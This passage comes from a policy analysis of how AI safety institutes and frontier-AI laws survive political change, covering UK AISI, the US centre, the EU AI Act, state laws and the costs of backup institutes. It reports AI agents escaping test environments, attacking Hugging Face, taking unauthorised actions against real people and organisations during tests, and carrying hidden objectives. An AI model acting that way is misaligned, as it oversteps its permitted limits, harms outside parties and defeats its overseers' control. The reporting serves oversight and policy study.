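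These sums pay for fewer testers than one might expect. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to the Indian Express, and all but senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year. Even if all 100 earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million. Much of the rest presumably goes to computing and outside research, including the more than £15 million in grants that UK AISI mentions. Extra money can expand computing and outside research fairly quickly, but the salary limit will still make it hard to recruit people from AI companies.

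### What one pair can show about correlation

The two histories can be compared with the earlier formulas, but the result depends on what counts as a failure. If each institute again has a 0.2 chance of failing in a decade, we can compare independent failures with the common-shock example, in which r is 0.39.

If the renamings of 2025 count as failures, both institutes failed, which has a probability of 0.04 if failures are independent and 0.1025 with the common shock. The record then favours correlation by about 2.6 to 1. If only the US centre's silence counts as a failure, the US institute failed and the UK one survived, which has a probability of 0.16 if failures are independent and 0.0975 with the common shock. The record then favours independence by about 1.6 to 1.

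The second way of scoring is easier to defend, because UK AISI kept its access to models and nearly all of its subjects after February 2025. But odds of 1.6 to 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Most of a decade remains, and UK AISI could also fail in that time.

Seth and Sankarapu hold that the two renamings had independent causes and shared only a direction. If so, even the match in 2025 would be weak evidence about r. But complete independence is hard to believe, because Kyle spoke only three days after Vance.

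### Institutes without a statute

Neither institute has a statute of its own, so Lutnick and Burnham could each make changes without legislative approval. Lutnick rewrote the US institute's mandate in a press statement, and Burnham moved the UK institute by reorganizing government departments.

Labour ministers promised to strengthen the British institute's role through an AI bill, which the party later postponed. Their statement on the UK Parliament website still uses the institute's old name. In March 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark still expressed a clear ambition to legislate (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

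By July the tone had changed. When asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd gave a similar answer in October. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that by May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was describing the institute as expertise inside government and treating regulation as a separate task.

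A statute could require an institute to publish its findings, give it a right to test models and limit a minister's power to dismiss its director. If the US centre had been legally required to publish, its supporters could have challenged the June 2026 order in court. But a statute would not guarantee money, and a determined government can work around one. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025 even though Congress had established it by law.

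Informality also has some advantages. Companies let UK AISI break their models' safeguards and then use its findings to repair them. They might share less with a body that could punish them for what it found.

The next change of governing party will test UK AISI more than Burnham's arrival. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative who founded it, still supports it and told an interviewer in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But he no longer leads his party, and neither its current leadership nor Reform UK appears to have set out a policy on the institute. In October 2026 Narayan accused people on the "further right" of wanting to let technology tycoons do as they please, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. He named no party, and an opponent's description is poor evidence of what either party would do in office.

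Reform UK has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content, because it considers the law a threat to free speech. Kyle's decision to keep the institute away from bias and speech may help protect the institute, since a Reform government would find less in its work to object to. A government that only wanted to save money could still close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

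## Binding AI rules that survived or were added

Most of the laws that bind frontier developers have survived since January 2025, and several are new. The clearest loss was President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked without needing a vote in Congress. Governments can also weaken a law by postponing it or not enforcing it, and the EU and South Korea have both postponed parts of their AI laws.

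### The EU's duties for frontier models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack and test them, including by deliberately trying to misuse them.

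These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

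The Commission has used these powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, the news site Arab48 reported.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, admits that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She says information requests are the normal first step and investigations could follow.

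### What the Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI by a year, to 2 August 2028, in regulated products such as medical devices, and by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for other high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, which is one reason the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the Act.

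The preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. American pressure may also have played a part. The Commission had wanted to link the new start date to the readiness of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Any further delay would need another law.

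Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The bans can apply to frontier developers because they cover general-purpose image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

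The Omnibus also put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of overseeing most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. For these systems, the office gained powers to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

At least one change weakened the rules for frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet the Act's duties. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve such a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have made it matter more to developers who had not signed. The amended text only requires the Commission to assess the code and publish the result. The loss is small because the duties apply whether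 or not a developer has signed.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply mainly to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. They must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign companies must have a representative in South Korea.

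The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No frontier developer would change its plans to avoid a fine that small. But the law does give officials a right to ask for information, and a later government could raise the fines more easily than it could pass a new law.

This section excludes Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, because it contains no penalties and no specific safety duties for frontier developers. The law promotes AI research and use, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate problems and give advice. A Japanese government that lost interest in AI safety could therefore abandon work on it without repealing anything.

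### American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

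New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million and had the ban removed. She signed the bill in December 2025, days after President Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws.

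SB 315 in Illinois is aimed at the same developers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered developers some protection in lawsuits if a private body approved by the state certified their models. Certification was voluntary, so SB 813 does not count here as a binding rule.

Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, but its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

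In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The original act covered high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models as such. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over it, but no court had yet ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

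### The record so far

The table sorts these rules by what has happened to them since January 2025. The EU bans, the high-risk duties and Colorado's law reach well beyond frontier developers.

| Outcome | Rule | In effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Kept | South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026, without fines for at least a year | 30 million won |
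| Added | California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Added | New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Added | EU bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material | December 2026 | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| Delayed | EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Weakened | EU power to give a code of practice general validity | Removed July 2026 | none |
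| Repealed | Biden's order on reporting by frontier developers | October 2023 to January 2025 | none of its own |
| Repealed | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Never; replaced May 2026 | $20,000 per violation |

When Trump took office, three democratic governments had binding rules for frontier developers that were in force or had passed the legislature: the EU, South Korea and the United States (Biden's order). Only the American rule is gone. If each rule had a 0.2 chance of failing, as in the earlier examples, the probability that only the American rule would fail is 0.128 with independent failures and 0.064 with the common shock, so the record favours independence by about 2 to 1.

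That result depends on counting the EU as a success. If we count the delay to its high-risk duties as a failure, two of the three rules failed, and the probability is about 0.03 on either assumption, so the record is no evidence for or against correlation. The American order was also much easier to revoke than a statute, so its loss may reflect the kind of rule it was more than how countries' politics are linked.

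The table also has a selection problem, because only places with rules could lose them. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia had no binding law for frontier developers in January 2025, so they cannot appear as failures. Places that pass such laws probably have stronger support for them than average. Including bills that never passed, such as those in Britain, Canada and Utah, would make the survival rate much lower. The EU's law covers 27 countries but counts as one rule, since a single repeal would remove it from all of them.

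### Federal preemption as a common shock

Passing laws in even a few states protects well against local repeal, since California's governor cannot repeal New York's law. But Congress can override all the state laws at once by passing a federal law that takes precedence, which is called preemption. Adding more states does not protect against this, just as adding more institutes does not protect against the shock described earlier that closes all of them.

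Congress has not yet passed a law blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

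EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Courts have not yet settled the question, but the Colorado case suggests that a lawsuit can help change a law without a judgment.

Technology companies have a serious argument for preemption. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, warns that conflicting rules and definitions are costly for companies that operate nationally, especially small ones. CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case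 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the draft offered in return a federal version of the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI, stronger enforcement and more money for the US testing centre. Prominent AI safety groups still rejected it. Leicht thinks they gave too little weight to real safety gains because they expected a better offer later and had allies who opposed any preemption.

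This kind of trade makes it harder for a society to spread its political risk. A federal law could require more of developers than SB 53 does and would cover all 50 states, but it would leave enforcement largely to the federal government. If a later administration stopped enforcing it, the states could no longer step in.

The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls under those subjects. The word "new" might spare laws already in force, but courts would probably have to decide.

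The midterm elections changed the bargaining over the bill by giving Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the bill's ban with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. A floor would threaten the strictest state laws much less than the ban would, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter.

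Trahan's new outline suggests that the safety groups were right to wait for a better offer, but that offer may never become law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override it, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. Even ending a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 Senate votes to stop, would require four Republican senators.

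The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any federal law are uncertain. A deadlock seems likely, because Democrats have little reason to pass the preemption Trump wants and he may veto stricter national rules. State laws would then survive, at least until the next presidential term begins in January 2029. States would still face lawsuits, funding conditions and letters like the one sent to Utah.

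Schruers, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued over preemption at a debate on 1 December, but all three said that AI needs more oversight, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Butler would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections. Fiefia wants Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

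### Why laws last

American state AI laws are hard to override in large part because many people in Washington can block a federal bill. Political scientists call each opportunity to block a bill a veto point, and the EU also has several. Only the Commission can propose a change to the AI Act, and both the European Parliament and the Council must then approve it.

These barriers are lower when most participants want the same change. The EU took more than three years to agree on the AI Act but only about eight months to amend it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

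The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. If the talks had failed, those duties would have applied automatically, so opponents of delay could have won by blocking a deal. Veto points protect whatever is already law, including a future start date. For the same reason, they make it hard to add rules for dangers legislators did not foresee.

Courts can protect a law from a government that ignores it, but they can also narrow it. One likely dispute is whether the EU Act covers AI models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked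 the AI platform Hugging Face. If judges rejected that view, the law would not cover a large part of the danger, even though no politician had voted to change it.

### How a law can be hollowed out

Delay is an easy way to weaken a law because nobody has to argue for repeal. The EU's standards were late, which made its high-risk rules harder to follow, and legislators cited that difficulty as a reason to postpone the rules. A government that disliked a law could cause the same kind of delay deliberately by underfunding the bodies that write the guidance. South Korea has kept its duties on schedule but postponed the fines, so for now developers can comply late without being fined.

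Weak enforcement is harder to notice. In an open letter to EU leaders, three nonprofits, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, say that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to use its full range of penalties if companies do not comply (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had difficulty finding out how many incidents had happened, which supports their case. Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

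The Omnibus directs the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office must still compete for money each year. Writing safety duties into law therefore does not remove the budget risk that an institute faces. The law can survive every election while the staff who enforce it become too few to test a frontier model.

The size of a fine also matters less than the chance of having to pay it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of $600 million is 600 times what one violation of SB 53 could cost, but it deters nobody if the Commission never does more than ask questions. California's smaller law may be more useful in some cases because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally, so officials may learn of a danger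 before a model goes on sale.

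## Can an institute abroad replace one lost at home?

A law can require developers to test their models, but a government still needs people who can check the results. If a country loses those people, an institute abroad may be able to do some of their work. Basis risk here is the risk that the foreign institute survives but cannot do what the lost one did. It is small for some tasks and very large for the rest.

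### Measuring how well a backup fits

Basis risk is a term from hedging in commodity markets. An airline worried about jet fuel prices may buy contracts that pay out when crude oil rises, because they are easier to trade than jet fuel contracts. The two prices usually move together. But if a refinery shutdown raises the price of jet fuel while crude stays flat, the airline pays more for fuel and gets nothing from its hedge.

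Let L be the loss and H the amount that one unit of the hedge pays. With h units, the remaining loss is L − hH, and its variance is

Var(L) − 2h·Cov(L, H) + h²·Var(H)

This is smallest when h = Cov(L, H)/Var(H). At that value, the remaining variance is Var(L)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between L and H. The best linear hedge therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance, which is the usual measure of hedge effectiveness. The hedge removes 81% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but only 25% when it is 0.5.

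This ρ is different from r, the correlation between institutes' failures. A government wants r to be low so that the backup survives, and ρ to be high so that the backup can replace what the government has lost.

Nobody can calculate ρ for AI safety institutes, because their work has no common unit and too few of them have failed. A cruder calculation is still useful. Let c be the chance that a surviving institute abroad can do a particular job, and let q be the chance that it fails too once the home institute has failed. The chance that nobody does the job is then

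p[1 − (1 − q)c]

In the common-shock example, p is 0.2 and q is 0.51. If the backup can always do the job (c = 1), the risk is 0.10, as before. If c is 0.5, the risk is 0.15. With c at 0.5, the risk is still 0.12 even if the backup fails independently of the home institute, so the backup's ability to do the job can matter as much as a low correlation.

### Methods and tools

An institute's published methods are the easiest part of its work to use abroad. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, in April 2024. Its later free tools include Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. NIST has published guidance on the statistics of model evaluations. A laboratory in Ottawa or Tokyo can keep using all of these whatever the British and American governments decide.

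The tests go out of date quickly. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and an OpenAI model broke into it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A government that had only copies of old tests would learn little about new models, so it also needs people who can build harder tests.

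### What Britain published about American models

The US centre's silence since June 2026 is a partial test of whether British work can replace American work. The table lists UK AISI's main published findings on American models in 2026. The source for most of them is the institute itself, but the May result comes from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* and the December result from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

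| Month | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network |
| May | A newer Claude Mythos | First model to complete all the institute's attack simulations |
| August | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | More unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |
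| December | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Took control of Zero Energy in every completed run |

These results are detailed enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the number of attempts (Mythos completed the attack in 3 out of 10), the computing budget and the main limitations, such as the lack of active defenders. The December report discloses a mistake in the test network that gave the models an easier start than the institute intended.

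British officials also used the results to advise companies. After the April test, ministers warned in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* that AI's hacking abilities were growing faster than expected. In December the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The British institute was already doing this work when the US centre was ordered to stop publishing. It had released its Mythos findings two months earlier, and it continued the work after the order.

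But the British findings in the table are nearly all about hacking and the behaviour of AI agents. UK AISI has published much less on how American models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its two biology posts in October 2026 covered open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. The Indian Express reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. That research probably includes findings about weapons, so another government would need an agreement to see them. UK AISI agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's institute, but sharing classified threat information normally requires a separate arrangement between governments.

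British testing also leaves out one subject that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to the US centre, namely whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censor answers. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing such findings. None of the posts that UK AISI listed up to late October appears to cover the subject, and British ministers had told the institute not to focus on freedom of speech.

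The US centre still published some work after the order to stop, including its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, in July, a joint test with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The order seems to have mainly affected findings on American models, where the British work is strongest.

UK AISI can serve as a backup for the US centre, but not the other way round. If Britain had closed UK AISI in the summer of 2026, the US centre could have kept informing its own government, but it could not have replaced the British findings for the public or other countries.

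### Whether developers acted on the findings

Developers seem to use what UK AISI finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says companies try to fix the problems and report back. He has an interest in saying so, but the companies' documents support at least part of his account.

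These documents do not prove that the repairs worked. Repairing a safeguard also costs a company much less than delaying a release, so the documents are weak evidence about whether developers would act on a British warning that a model was too dangerous to sell.

The US government has used much stronger powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

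Neither a British body nor the US centre could have done this. The power belonged to the Commerce Department, which would keep it if the centre closed. Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A foreign institute that replaced the centre would therefore need to take over its testing and publications, but would not need power over developers, which the centre never had.

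### Access that Washington can withdraw

The June order also showed how easily the United States can cut off foreign testers. It covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In 2024, Britain announced a San Francisco office for its institute, partly to be near the developers. Under an order like this, British staff there would need a licence, like their colleagues in London.

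Cyber defenders from allied countries lost access too, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

In September the restriction targeted testing more directly. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Later that month, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

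American officials said they wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, a reasonable concern when a model can find unrepaired flaws. UK AISI's August incident also showed that a foreign laboratory can lose control of a test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real targets on the internet, and the institute took about an hour to contain the incident after discovering it.

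Britain got its access back within weeks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a change in US policy after British lobbying. Narayan said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology. A government with a weaker institute, or less influence in Washington, might not have won the same concession.

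British access to unreleased models could become less reliable just when it is needed, which financiers call wrong-way risk. An American government that wants less public testing can silence its own centre and also discourage companies from working with foreign ones. Suppose UK AISI can normally test an unreleased model with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.3 when the US centre has fallen silent. A backup is needed only in the second case, so the lower figure applies. In the common-shock example, it gives a 0.17 chance that nobody does the job, compared with 0.11 for the higher figure.

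An institute that lost early access could still test models after release if the developer sold them in its country. But it would be testing them with the safeguards in place, and the public would already be using them.

It could also test open-weight models without asking anyone. UK AISI found in July that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So even without American cooperation, a foreign institute could learn roughly what frontier models could do several months before. It would learn much less about American models' safeguards or their tendency to act without permission, since these differ between developers.

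### The EU's market power

The EU is a better backup than Britain for legal power over developers, because the European Commission's powers do not rely on developers' goodwill. But the Commission's power over a company depends on that company wanting to sell in the EU.

That condition is least likely to be met for the models that governments most want to examine. While Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the Commission probably had little legal basis to demand to test it. An American export order can also take a model off the European market against the developer's wishes. When this happened in June, the Commission could not reverse the order. It did warn that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

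British testers often see a model before its release, when problems are easier to fix, but they can lose that access suddenly. The Commission's strongest powers apply later, and a developer that wants European customers cannot easily avoid them. If the US government blocked early British testing again, the Commission could still question the developer once the model went on sale in Europe. But Britain is outside the EU, so its institute would need an agreement with the Commission to see the answers.

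### What only the developers' own country can protect

Foreign institutes can serve as a backup for published methods, public test results and, as long as Washington allows it, testing before release, but they are a poor substitute for inspection inside a company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators access to unfinished versions of its models, source code, training data and the researchers responsible. OpenAI could also invite UK AISI's researchers in, but Britain could not require it to, and another export order could block their access.

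A foreign institute that sees only a model's answers may miss the hidden objectives that Seth and Sankarapu worry about, whereas an evaluator inside the company might find evidence of those objectives in the training records.

Foreign institutions would also struggle to replace the power to act against a developer over work it does entirely in its home country. American courts have direct authority over the companies' offices, employees and records. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A foreign government could fine OpenAI for harm within its own territory, but would find it much harder to obtain internal records or stop a training run in California.

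For these functions, the best backup for a federal institute is another American body that answers to different politicians, such as a state government. It has less basis risk than a British institute because it has direct legal authority over the developers. But its failure would probably be more correlated with the federal institute's, since Congress can override state laws but not British ones.

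## What a second institute costs

A backup institute costs money every year, even in years when nothing happens to the first one. Much of the money pays for things an institute needs before it can run its first test. Two small institutes therefore cost more than one larger institute that does the same number of tests.

### Fixed costs and the cost of each test

Let F be an institute's yearly fixed costs, which don't depend on how many evaluations it does. They include secure computers, staff with security clearance, specialists in biology and hacking, and the people who manage relations with developers. Let v be the extra cost of one more evaluation, mainly computing and staff time. An institute that does q evaluations a year then has an average cost per evaluation of

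F/q + v

Average cost falls steeply at first as output grows, then levels off. Economists use the term "minimum efficient scale" for the smallest output at which average cost is close to its lowest level.

Suppose an institute's annual fixed cost, F, is $8 million and each evaluation adds a cost, v, of $100,000. Ten evaluations a year would cost $900,000 each, and 40 would cost $300,000 each. One institute could do all 40 for $12 million. Two institutes that did 20 each would cost $20 million, and two that each did all 40 would cost $24 million. The average cost per evaluation would come within 25% of v only at 320 evaluations a year. Frontier developers probably don't release enough models to keep even one institute that busy, so each additional institute adds nearly its full fixed cost.

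Published details of real tests suggest that v can be small. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test that three institutes ran on two openly available models. In the basic version, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). That is at most about 3 billion tokens per model, which would cost under $15,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. More capable models can work productively for longer, so testing them may cost much more.

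Staff time is the larger part of v. In another part of the same exercise, two AI agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people graded the results. If grading one attempt took ten minutes, the roughly 2,800 attempts would have taken one person about 12 weeks.

Salaries also account for much of F. Thirty technical staff would cost $3.8 million to $5.3 million a year at UK AISI's base pay, or $6 million to $10.2 million at METR's. Specialist facilities can cost far more. In October 2026 the British government set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, The Straits Times reported. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats rather than test frontier models, so its budget is only a rough guide to what an institute's biology team would need to spend.

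The US centre gives a rough check on these numbers. Its budgets for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 totalled $30 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if the entire $30 million had gone to those evaluations, they would have cost less than $750,000 each on average. A new institute without the centre's classified facilities would probably pay more.

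Congress doesn't know how much the centre needs either. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give it a basis in law provides $20 million a year, but he told a hearing in July 2026 that it really needed closer to $100 million. He had earlier withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could say exactly what the work would require.

### Budgets and staff outside Britain and the United States

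Few other governments publish enough to estimate F or v. The budgets below come from the Centre for Future Generations, and the EU staff figure comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. There is no comparable count of published frontier evaluations for these bodies. The last column instead shows what each did in the three joint tests that the international network published in 2024 and 2025, based mainly on Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

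| | Budget | Staff | Own frontier evaluations | Part in joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's safety unit | Unknown; €46.5 million to set up the whole office (2024) | 36 (July 2026) | Unknown | Ran models in one |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024–29) | Unknown | Unknown | Translation and analysis; no documented runs |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Co-led two |
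| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ran models in one |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up a wider research centre (2022) | Unknown | At least one (by 2024) | Led or co-led all three |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ran models in two |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ran models in one |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not a network member |

Even the EU figure is uncertain. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and regulation units together had 71 staff and were expected to gain about 40 more posts in 2027.

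The staff and budget figures don't show a clear minimum size for an effective institute. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times the US centre's staff, which would give the US centre about 30 people. With that staff and $10 million a year, the US centre regularly tested models before their release. Canada's budget works out at about US$7 million a year, but Canada has no documented model runs in the joint tests. The EU unit has slightly more people than the US centre but only gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

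An institute may need about 30 specialists and good access to developers before it can regularly test unreleased models, but this guess relies heavily on one American case. Even if a dozen institutes all published their budgets, they would be too few to establish a threshold, because the better-funded ones also tend to have better access and stronger political support.

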